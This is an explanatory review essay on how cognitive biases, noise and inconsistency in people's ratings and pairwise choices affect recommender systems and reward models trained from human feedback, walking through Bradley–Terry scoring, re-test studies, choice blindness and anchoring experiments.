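# Cognitive biases in preference elicitation for recommender systems, and what they imply for learning from human feedback

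## How recommender systems and AI training ask people what they prefer

Preference elicitation means learning what people prefer by asking them questions or having them rate or choose between options. Recommender systems, which pick films, songs, products or news for a particular person, depend on it. Many begin by asking that person to rate a few items or describe what they want. Developers of AI chatbots now do something similar when they show a person two answers to the same request and ask which is better. In both cases, a program uses the replies to predict people's preferences among items or answers that nobody has judged. If the way people were asked biased their replies, the program learns that bias along with their preferences.

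A person's stated preference is what she says, rates or picks when asked. It can differ from what she does when nobody asks, and from what she would endorse after thinking it over.

### Ratings, critiques and clicks

The best-known way to turn ratings into recommendations is collaborative filtering. *Psychology-informed Recommender Systems* (Lex, Kowald and colleagues, 2021) describes it as starting from a table of users and items in which most ratings are missing. The algorithm predicts the missing ratings, either by comparing users or items directly or by first representing both with a small number of dimensions. It then recommends the items with the highest predicted ratings that the user has not yet tried. A distorted rating can therefore change what is recommended to people other than the one who gave it.

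Content-based filtering looks for items that share attributes, such as genre, with things the user liked before. Knowledge-based systems need no history because they ask users for their requirements. *Towards psychology-aware preference construction in recommender systems* (2021), an overview from Graz University of Technology, classifies the forms that users' answers can take. One-shot systems store preferences as keywords, categories or ratings, while conversational systems work with attribute values ("under 300 euros") and critiques. A critique is a reply to a suggested item, such as "like this camera, but lighter". The user judges relative to that item, so the system's choice of what to suggest has a good deal of influence over the answer.

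Recommender systems also infer preferences from clicks, purchases and listening histories, which require no effort from the user and accumulate in enormous numbers. Lex and colleagues report a study by Knijnenburg and colleagues that compared explicit and implicit methods using five versions of a system. In one version, users assigned weights to item attributes themselves; in another, the system inferred the weights from their browsing; a hybrid combined the two. The other two versions were a plain ranked list and a list that users could sort. Most users preferred the hybrid, which left them some control.

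Clicks are a poor check on what people say they prefer, because the layout of a list affects clicks even when nobody is asked a question. Lex and colleagues cite work in which users tended to inspect only the first few items of a list. Schedl, Lesota and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem*, point out that position affects clicks, which are then used to train the next version of the model. Asking questions has side effects too. Lex and colleagues cite evidence that a short, transparent round of questions makes users more satisfied and makes later recommendations seem to fit better.

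### From a choice between two responses to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce the kind of outputs that people judge to be better. Nathan Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual pipeline. Developers start with a language model that has learnt to continue text, and fine-tune it on example answers so that it follows instructions. They then collect comparisons between outputs. For example, *Lecture 8* of Lambert's accompanying course uses the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." The developers obtain two poems, and an annotator reads both and picks one. Annotators are people who judge AI outputs to produce training data, usually for pay and under written guidelines. Developers need their judgement because there is no answer key for a poem like this.

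The developers then use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single score. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they did not. In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the version that began this stage, because the language model can otherwise learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly. Nobody reads most of these responses. Annotators influence this stage only through the reward model, which applies whatever patterns it learned from their choices to prompts that no annotator saw.

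The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably people choose the higher-scored one. The chance of choosing A is 50% if the scores are equal or β is 0. If A scores one point higher, people choose it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 62% of the time at β = 0.5. If A scores three points higher, those figures rise to 95% and 82%.

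To fit the reward model, the developers penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the annotator made. A probability of 73% for that choice gives a penalty of 0.31, and a probability of 27% gives 1.31. Lambert writes the formula without β, which amounts to setting it to 1. This doesn't affect prediction, because doubling β and halving every score leaves all the probabilities the same. For the same reason, developers cannot tell from the choices alone whether people are judging a large difference in quality carelessly or a small one carefully.

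The formula has no term for which response stood on the left, how the question was worded, or what else the annotator had just read. It also requires comparisons to be consistent with each other. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then the gap between A and C is two points and A must beat C 88% of the time. In the same lecture, Lambert traces the justification for using a single score to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947). The theorem requires, among other things, that preferences be complete and transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). He argues that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the comparison is complicated.

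That is a fair objection to using the theorem to justify Bradley–Terry, but it is less damaging to Bradley–Terry as a working approximation. A formula can be wrong in its details and still rank responses well, provided its errors are not systematic, so researchers need to check whether they are.

### Who gives the judgements in 2026

Much of this work goes through commercial vendors. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter in the online edition of his book, describes the process as of 2026. A developer signs a contract, agrees with the vendor on long written instructions covering many corner cases, and receives labelled comparisons in weekly batches. A smaller contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, because the first weeks are spent on calibration. The instructions normally stay private,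 but OpenAI published those for InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. They later disappeared from the web, and Lambert recovered a copy.

The annotator typically sees two responses and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale has a tie in the middle. Anthropic used an eight-point scale for early versions of its Claude models, and because an even number of points leaves no middle option, annotators have to favour one response. Most trainers then keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected, so a slight preference for B counts as much as a strong one.

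Ordinary users supply judgements too. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked them to pick one, many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and image generators such as Midjourney record which of several pictures a user selects. Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and may declare a tie, has built a business on these comparisons. According to Lambert's lecture, its annualised revenue reached about $100 million within about eight months of starting to sell tests to companies.

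Lambert calls interface design more an art than a science, since few people have studied how subtle changes affect the way users interact with a model. For example, users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, even though they would like the answer sooner. He also asks, in a question inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the responses, given that people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

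Developers now often use an LLM judge, a language model that evaluates outputs in place of a person. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says developers made this shift because LLM judges are cheaper and faster than people, and because models of GPT-4's class made the substitution work. People outside the companies don't know what mix of human and AI preference data went into the latest models. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer sets, and as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the collection methods. Outsiders therefore usually can't check whether a screen layout biased the human answers used to train a particular chatbot.

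### Bias, noise and selection

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not matter, such as a number on the screen. Noise is variation in answers with no consistent direction. The formula above shows why it is a mistake to use both words loosely for "bad data", as people often do.

Suppose response A is truly one point better than response B. Tired annotators, with β = 0.5, pick A only 62% of the time, so a single answer from them is weak evidence, but a thousand answers still favor A by about 620 to 380. Now suppose that alert annotators, with β = 1, favor the response on the left as much as if it were 1.5 points better, and that B is always on the left. The effective gap is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so A gets only 38% of the votes, and a thousand answers favor B by about 620 to 380. An analyst can't tell from the counts alone whether the winning response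 is better or was just shown on the left. Collecting ten thousand more answers would average out the tired annotators' noise, but it would only make the wrong result look more certain if the annotators were biased toward the left.

Selection bias comes from who answers and what they answer about, so a set of answers can mislead even if each one is accurate. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, so a film's average rating comes from viewers already inclined to like it. Schedl and colleagues mention this problem (the missing ratings are not missing at random) but set it aside because recommender researchers have already given it a lot of attention. In AI feedback, neither professional annotators working under guidelines nor the users who bother to press thumbs-down are a representative sample of the people who use the chatbot. A more representative panel would help with selection bias,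 but it would not correct a tendency to favour the left-hand response if the whole panel shares it.

Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists as an open question whether disagreement among annotators is noise or reflects real differences in preference. If half of them prefer terse answers and half prefer chatty ones, their votes will split evenly, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes will score the two responses as equally good, even though every annotator prefers one to the other.

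In his book, Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. This is plausible, since one LLM judge can repeat the same error across a whole dataset, while people err in different ways. But human feedback is low in bias only compared with AI feedback. In his chapter on preference data, he warns of common biases, including judging a response largely by its opening, preferring long answers, and preferring answers that agree with one's stated beliefs.

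### What the reviews of recommender research cover

Researchers on recommender systems have had lists of such biases for years. *Biases in Decision Making*, a six-page workshop paper by Felfernig (2014), covers decoys (inferior options that make a similar option look better), the advantage of first and last positions, framing, priming, default settings and anchoring (the pull of a judgement towards a value or item seen beforehand). It mentions that hundreds more exist. Much of its evidence concerns what people click, remember or select once the products are on display. The evidence that bears most directly on elicitation is in the few lines on anchoring, which cite an experiment where people gave higher ratings after experimenters had raised other users' ratings.

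The 2021 Graz overview deals more directly with asking people what they prefer. It connects the forms of answer described earlier to personality, emotional state and cognitive biases, on the premise that people construct their preferences during the recommendation process rather than starting with them. It also discusses ways to counteract the biases.

Lex and colleagues cover a much wider range of systems, including those inspired by models of memory and attention, those that adapt to personality and those that respond to mood, with one chapter on decision-making. They went through selected journals and conferences, searched Google Scholar with 17 phrases, and followed up references. The phrases include "nudging recommender systems" and "persuasion recommender", but none contains the word "elicitation", "rating" or "bias", so their method limits what they could find on elicitation. They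 conclude that most work on decision biases has detected them in recommendation scenarios, and that the field needs more work on preventing or reducing them.

Schedl and colleagues take the opposite attitude to biases from most of this literature, arguing that some can be useful if a recommender takes them into account. They report three small experiments:

- They removed adjectives from job advertisements, and a trained model then judged more of the suitable candidates unsuitable.
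- In a survey of American users of music streaming, 48 of the 88 who both made and played playlists said they played their own more often than other people's, and 18 said the reverse.
- In listening data from 11,776 users, people in each of ten countries played more domestic music than chance would produce. In Finland the share was 17%, against 2.3% of the available tracks.

None of these findings tests whether the way a question is asked changes the answer. The first concerns a model's judgement, not a person's. The playlist result is meant to illustrate the Ikea effect, the extra value people put on things they have worked on, but people also fill their playlists with songs they already love, which alone would produce the same result. The Finns' fondness for songs in their own language is a legitimate preference. The paper uses "cognitive bias" to cover more than shifts caused by something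 irrelevant, which matters when applying its findings to AI feedback.

A more systematic search found only four relevant papers. In *Toward Natural Language Mitigation Strategies for Cognitive Biases in Recommender Systems*, Rieger, Theune and Tintarev (2020) looked for tested ways to reduce users' biases. In July 2020 they ran one search string through SpringerLink and the ACM Digital Library. A paper had to contain at least one term for each of bias, recommenders, the domain (news, social media, search or information seeking) and mitigation. Of the 257 hits, they excluded 40 as outside the domain, 137 that proposed no remedy for human bias, 66 without a user study, 5 that did not measure bias and 5 that they could not obtain. Three of the remaining four papers deal with how people select items or contacts. Only the fourth, by Pommeranz and colleagues, deals with preference elicitation,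 and it lists framing, anchoring and loss aversion as possible biases without measuring them.

The low count, one paper in four and that one without a measurement, is partly an artefact of the search. The list of bias terms includes "confirmation bias", "homophily" and "decoy effect" but neither "anchoring" nor "framing", and the domain filter excludes much of the work on products and entertainment. Felfernig's paper, six years older, already cites both an anchoring experiment on ratings and a method for removing the bias from them, and neither is among the four. Rieger and colleagues show only that in news, social media and search, hardly anyone had tested a remedy for bias applied when people are asked what they prefer. Experiments on elicitation do exist, but they are scattered across other domains and listed under the names of particular biases.

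None of these reviews was written to inform AI training. Lambert asked for work connecting the two in a post on his newsletter, Interconnects, written after OpenAI released GPT-4. He noted that psychology, cognitive science and research on human–computer interaction had all studied human preferences, pointed to the recommender literature in particular, and wrote that "we need a review paper connecting this literature". He complained that the large laboratories reported preference learning as a pipeline and judged a reward model by whether it helped the final product, without asking how well it matched what people prefer.

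The three effects Lambert quoted from a recommender paper are a slightly odd fit here because they change what a person likes over time. People come to like what they see often, they return to activities that have rewarded them, and their happiness drifts back to its earlier level after a change in fortune. Lambert worried that even a well-instructed annotator would shift in this way. An anchor or a leading question, however, can change someone's answer without changing their tastes. Collecting fresh data addresses the drift, but a misleading question has to be replaced. In his 2026 lecture, Lambert still lists as an open problem whether a choice between two responses captures the preference it was meant to measure.

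## Preferences formed in the act of answering

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a person already has a score in mind for a response before being asked about it. Psychologists have documented counterexamples since the 1960s. Sometimes people work out what they prefer while they are answering, and sometimes they answer without preferring anything. Two annotators can click the same button for different reasons, and how a developer should treat the click depends on the reason.

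### Five things an answer can be

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell her sister that she can't stand her sister's fiancé. Response A tells her to say so plainly. Response B suggests asking the sister some questions first. An annotator picks B, and at least five things could explain that choice.

- It could be a stable preference. She has long thought that people should keep out of their relatives' engagements, and she would pick B again next month, even with the responses swapped on the screen or the instructions reworded.
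- It could be a constructed preference, which she put together while answering from whatever considerations were salient. She cares about honesty and about family peace, and B happens to mention the wedding, which made her think of peace. Had her previous task been about a friend keeping a secret, she might have picked A.
- It could be a non-attitude, an answer with no opinion behind it. She has no view on the matter, but the form won't let her continue until she picks something. If the developer asked again, she would be as likely to pick A.
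- It could be the product of a faulty question. The instructions ask which response is more "helpful", which she takes to mean kinder, while the developer meant more informative. She picks B every time and means it, but she is answering a question that the developer did not ask.
- It could be noise. She prefers A but misread a sentence or clicked the wrong button, and on most other days she would pick A.

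A single click is compatible with all five, so researchers have to ask more than once. If they repeat the identical question many times, someone with a real preference and occasional lapses will mostly pick the same response, while someone with no opinion will split her answers evenly. An annotator who has read both responses carefully and finds them equally good will also split evenly if she can't declare a tie. Repetition can't distinguish a stable preference from a consistent misreading of the question, because both produce the same answer each time. To find a faulty question, researchers have to ask people how they understood it. A constructed preference can also look stable as long as everything around the question stays the same, so researchers have to change something irrelevant, such as the order or the wording.

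The evidence for non-attitudes comes mainly from opinion surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recount this finding in *Position* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Respondents with no opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option can dramatically change the distribution of answers. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete responses is often easier than answering an abstract political question, and they expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better. They worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

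### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence for constructed preferences is the preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. They compared people's choices with their bids for pairs of gambles, one offering a good chance of a modest win and the other a small chance of a large one. For example, a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 are each worth $9 on average. Many people would rather play the safer gamble, but many of the same people put a higher price on the long shot. The usual explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the size of the prize, whereas they give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing between the gambles.

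Suppose someone prices the safer gamble at $8 and the long shot at $12, but would rather play the safer one. If she acted on these answers, a trader could sell her the long shot for $12, exchange it for the safer gamble, which she prefers, and buy that back for $8, leaving her $4 poorer and with neither gamble.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain these reversals well, because in the standard result they run mostly in one direction. If people were equally careless when choosing and when pricing, about as many would make the opposite mistake, choosing the long shot and pricing the safer gamble higher. No pair of fixed scores for the two gambles can produce both the order from choosing and the order from pricing. So a developer who asks annotators to choose between responses could get the opposite ranking from one who asks them to score each response, even if both record the answers accurately.

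### Rating the same thing twice

Recommender researchers found a milder version of the problem when they asked people to rate the same films again. Will Hill and colleagues did this in 1995 with an early video recommender and found that people don't exactly reproduce their own ratings. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver measured this noise in *I Like It... I Like It Not* (2009) by having people rate films repeatedly.

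This inconsistency limits how well any program can predict ratings. Suppose a woman's ratings of a film scatter around her usual opinion with a standard deviation of half a star. Two of her ratings will typically differ by about 0.7 stars (0.5 × √2, since both contain an error). A program that predicted her usual opinion exactly would still typically miss any single rating by half a star. Recommender researchers call this limit the magic barrier, and *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) treats it as a natural limitation on assessing recommenders. A better algorithm can't remove this error, but averaging a person's repeated ratings of the same film can reduce it in the data.

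The limit comes only from noise. A bias that added half a star to every rating would leave the ratings just as predictable.

Memory makes re-tests harder to interpret. People who remember their earlier rating may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. People who have half forgotten the film have to reconstruct an opinion from what they still recall, so the interval between watching and rating matters as well as the interval between the two ratings. In *Remembering the Stars?*, Bollen, Graus and Willemsen (2012) studied how time affects the preferences people retrieve from memory. Annotators of AI responses have the text in front of them, so a fading memory of it can't explain why they change their minds.

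People sometimes change their preferences when asked to compare the same answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the 24 mismatches may be moves to "about the same", which was also an option, rather than reversals.

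Suppose, however, that all the mismatches were reversals. If every comparison was equally hard, people who repeat themselves 68% of the time must be picking their usual favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Even a program that always predicted the usual favourite would then be right only 80% of the time. If some comparisons were certain and the rest were coin flips, this limit would fall to 68%. The same reasoning gives a limit of between 74% and 85% for the "much better" pairs. The researchers' reward model predicted 72.8% of choices on pairs of that kind, which may be close to the best possible accuracy, but a re-test of 46 comparisons by ten people is too small to show how close.

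People who disagree with each other can still each answer consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet when annotators saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point. Each annotator seems to have had a fairly steady idea of similarity that others did not share. People may well be less steady about what they like than about how similar two responses are.

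### Consistency tests on AI feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check whether answers are preferences before they aggregate them. They divide annotations into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts (the faulty questions above, along with confusion and inattention) and genuine preferences, some of which are not yet fully formed. Noise has no category of its own. They propose four tests of whether a person answers consistently:

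- at different times;
- when the wording changes but the meaning does not;
- when the order of presentation changes;
- across different items that concern the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests of time and wording to existing datasets, including PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from many countries and deliberately gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good. Ghafouri and colleagues report that in 136 of 683 pairs of very similar items (20%), the same person had scored the two items at least 15 points apart out of 100. In an appendix, they report that the share was 55% of 43,933 pairs when they used a wider pool at the same similarity threshold.

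Neither number is a re-test rate. In 71 of the 136 pairs, the prompts or responses differed, and PRISM's participants were supposed to score different responses differently. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, response and model, and these are real changes of mind, by between 15 and 90 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected these pairs because the scores differed, and they don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so the pairs show that such reversals happen but not how often.

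Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 inconsistencies as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, a person scored the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. They classified this as a constructed preference because a reader could find the reply either balanced or evasive. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and other generic messages as non-attitudes, and cite this as support for their categories. That support is weak because they had classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

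The other dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar requests. The ratings within a pair differed by at least 15 points in 36% of 673 cases. However, Ghafouri and colleagues had judged that four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as the age of a child at risk. Most of the gaps came from those four pairs, and many of them may be sensible.

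The remaining three pairs are a fairer test, because Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two requests in each pair equivalent, although a single researcher made that judgment. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. For two requests about finding vulnerabilities in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the differences cancelled out as noise would. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65, a gap that more annotators would not remove. It may be a framing effect, or people may have seen a real difference between "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms" and "maximize reactor power output".

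### Whom a consistency filter removes

In Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings, so that someone who simply uses the whole scale would not look inconsistent. When they split the annotators at the median inconsistency score, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

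They then repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% matches the two counts added together (28 out of 150, or 18.7%), though Ghafouri and colleagues attribute it to removing the inconsistent annotators alone. They also don't report how many verdicts change when half of the annotators are removed at random, regardless of consistency. Verdicts change easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues chose borderline requests, aiming for 64% of them to fall in the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

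A bigger difficulty is that an annotator's ratings can vary within a theme without being inconsistent. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and people's ratings broadly followed the intended levels. One annotator might rate every request about crime at 90, while another rates a question about picking locks at 20 and a plan for a kidnapping at 95. If both rate harmless topics near zero, the filter will favour the first annotator, even though the second may be reading more carefully. This could also explain why "consistent" annotators look strict. If someone finds nearly everything in a theme very harmful, their ratings will cluster near 100, where there is little room to vary.

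Alternatively, the filter may be removing bad data. Careless annotators may drift towards the middle of the scale, and if attentive people rate most requests above 50, the careless ones will look lenient.

The filter doesn't seem to remove any one demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and personality explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. Some of these traits do predict harm ratings. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower ones, though traits alone explained only about 2% of the variance. But a filter can shift a panel's opinions without changing its demographics, and this one removed the more permissive half. To find out whether those people were unreliable or just lenient, researchers would have to show everyone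 the same requests twice and check whether the people who contradicted themselves were also the lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering by their measure produces a better reward model.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also fail to notice when someone tells them they chose something else, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used the same kind of swap on AI feedback.

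Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, they saw a single response on a new page under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had not selected. In 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), the participant did not object. One participant, who had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it says that Lucifer is a planet.

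That example is less typical than one might infer from the 91%. Wu used language models to classify people's written justifications and checked the results by hand. In 42 trials (21%), the justification matched the swapped response. In 69 (34.5%), it matched the response the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 71 (35.5%), it was too vague to assign to either ("Good response. I like it"). So when people did not object, they more often justified their own choice than the substitute. Some may have taken the swap for a glitch and not mentioned it; nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. All 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 participants, who objected to 41% of their swaps.

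Wu concludes that the signal entering RLHF depends on how people are asked, in ways they cannot detect themselves. This goes too far as a claim about training labels, because the software recorded each choice before the swap, which affected only the page that followed. In ordinary annotation, nobody replaces the chosen response, so an annotator who would have missed a swap still contributes the label she clicked. She may have chosen for good reasons and forgotten the details of the text a few seconds later. Wu's other experiments deliberately corrupt labels to measure the effect on a reward model, but the human experiment does not estimate how many labels are wrong to begin with.

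Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely above chance. But those labels came from other people, so the low agreement could reflect careless answers, differences in taste, or pairs of nearly equal quality. Only re-testing the same people could separate these explanations.

The experiment gives developers a reason not to rely on written justifications to check quality. An annotator may write a fluent explanation without remembering which response she chose, let alone why. Developers who ask annotators to review their earlier choices should show both responses again. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face preferred it in later choices, so a display error could alter later labels.

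### What a wavering choice is still worth

An annotator whose choices vary with context can still have a preference. If she picks A over B in 75% of the contexts in which someone might ask her, it is reasonable to say that she weakly prefers A. The Bradley–Terry formula was made for this case. With β set to 1, a probability of 75% corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points between A and B. Economists call such models random utility models, and the models allow a person's answers to vary.

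Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, where people weigh legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. They make exceptions for non-attitudes and for answers that vary with something a model should not learn, such as the order of the responses.

The exception for non-attitudes is the less worrying of the two. Suppose half of the annotators pick A 90% of the time and the other half have no opinion and flip a coin. A then gets 70% of the votes, and the estimated gap shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.8. The developer has wasted money and underestimated the preference, but still ranks A first. The problem is more serious if annotators without an opinion share a habit, such as picking the longer response, because their votes then all go to the same response.

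The 75% also depends on the mix of contexts that produced it. Unless the developer varies the order and wording, part of it may come from the layout.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded "slightly better" judgments as too inconsistent and kept only the "much better" ones, which made up 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had expressed a preference. This reduced noise if the slight preferences were arbitrary, but discarded a good deal of usable information if they were real but weak. People repeated 17 of 29 slight preferences, though random answers could easily have produced that many repeats.

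## Anchoring on a number or an earlier item

Anchoring, the pull towards something seen beforehand, can happen even when the anchor is obviously arbitrary. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates moved towards the number on the wheel. Arbitrary numbers also affect bids for products. In *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues recount an experiment in which people thought of the last two digits of their social security number before bidding. Those with higher numbers bid 60% to 120% more.

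A film rating has no true number to check it against, unlike an estimate of how many countries are in Africa. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to see different anchors and compare the groups' average ratings. If the averages differ, the anchor caused the difference, though researchers can't tell whose rating is wrong.

When people rate items or judge AI responses, the anchor can take three forms:

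- a number on the screen, such as the rating that the system predicts they will give;
- the item they judged just before;
- the opening of an item, which they read before the rest.

### Altered predictions on MovieLens

MovieLens, a film site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, predicts how its users will rate films. In *Is Seeing Believing*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested whether these predictions change the ratings users give. They asked users to re-rate films. When the page showed no prediction, users were largely consistent with their earlier ratings. For other films, the page showed a "prediction" one point above or below the user's earlier rating, and the new ratings tended to move in that direction. Some users switched from negative to positive or the reverse, according to a press release about the study reprinted in Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone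 bad*.

In a second experiment, users rated films they had not rated before. Some saw predictions that the researchers had skewed upwards or downwards, while a control group saw the accurate ones. Both groups rated towards the number they saw. Users expressed dissatisfaction when the predictions were inaccurate, so a prediction can apparently influence people even when they have a low opinion of the system that produced it.

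Many of these users had seen the films long before. Someone who has half forgotten a film might reasonably use the predicted rating as a hint about how much she liked it, especially if she knows that the site computes predictions from her own ratings. It would be less reasonable for the prediction to influence people who have just seen the film.

### Rating something just watched

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011) and later in the journal article *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences* (2013). In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most also saw a number presented as a recommender system's prediction for them, but the researchers had picked either 1.5 or 4.5 at random. Some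 people saw the number before the episode and some afterwards, and one group read that the system was "in its early stages of development". The 29 people who saw no number gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

| When viewers saw the number | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
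| Before the episode, from an "early stage" system | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

The two anchors are three stars apart, so a gap of 0.70 means ratings moved about 0.23 stars per star of difference between them. The gap was still 0.55 when people saw the anchor after the episode, when it could no longer affect how much they had laughed.

The low number (1.5) reduced the average rating by 0.44 stars from the 3.22 given by people who saw no number. The high number (4.5) raised it by 0.26 stars, which could have been chance. Most of the difference between the two effects disappears after adjusting for distance, because 1.5 is further from 3.22 than 4.5 is. Per star of distance, the low number moved ratings by 0.26 stars and the high number by 0.20.

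The second experiment used a working recommender. Each of 197 people watched a programme that was new to them and that the algorithm had predicted they would rate between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Each person saw either the true prediction, a number 1.5 stars above it, a number 1.5 stars below it, or no number. On average, their ratings differed from the true prediction by +0.40 stars with the raised number, +0.13 with the true one, −0.12 with the lowered one and +0.14 with no number. Raising and lowering the prediction therefore had almost equal and opposite effects, of about 0.17 stars per star of distortion. Among the 102 people who happened to get the same comedy, nearly all of the effect came from the raised number, the opposite of what the first experiment had suggested. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that such asymmetries depend on the programme and average out over many programmes.

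In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes without seeing predicted ratings, then 40 more with predictions shown. The researchers had altered most of these predictions by half a star, one star or one and a half stars. Each star of distortion moved people's ratings by 0.35 stars on average. The effect grew steadily with the size of the distortion. There was no threshold below which people ignored it, and no sign that they discounted larger distortions.

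People varied widely in how much they followed the number. The correlation between the distortion and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, a wider range than chance would easily produce with about 40 jokes per person. Some people seem to have ignored the predictions almost completely.

### Uncertainty, priming or trust

Psychologists have offered several explanations for anchoring, and they imply different remedies. One is that people who are unsure what they think may start from the number on the screen, adjust away from it, and stop at the first rating that seems plausible. This fits the MovieLens users who were trying to recall old films. It fits less well for people who had just watched an episode, although they may still have been unsure whether a mildly funny sitcom deserved 3 stars or 3.5.

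If anchoring worked through priming, a high number would bring to mind what is good about sitcoms, and the viewer would then notice the better jokes while watching. The number should therefore have a larger effect when shown before the episode than after it. Adomavicius and colleagues found no significant difference between the two timings and inferred that anchoring happens when people form their answer. But each group had only about 30 people. The gaps of 0.70 and 0.55 stars differ by 0.15, and the published averages and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.33 for that difference, so priming could cause a substantial part of the effect without producing a significant difference in this experiment.

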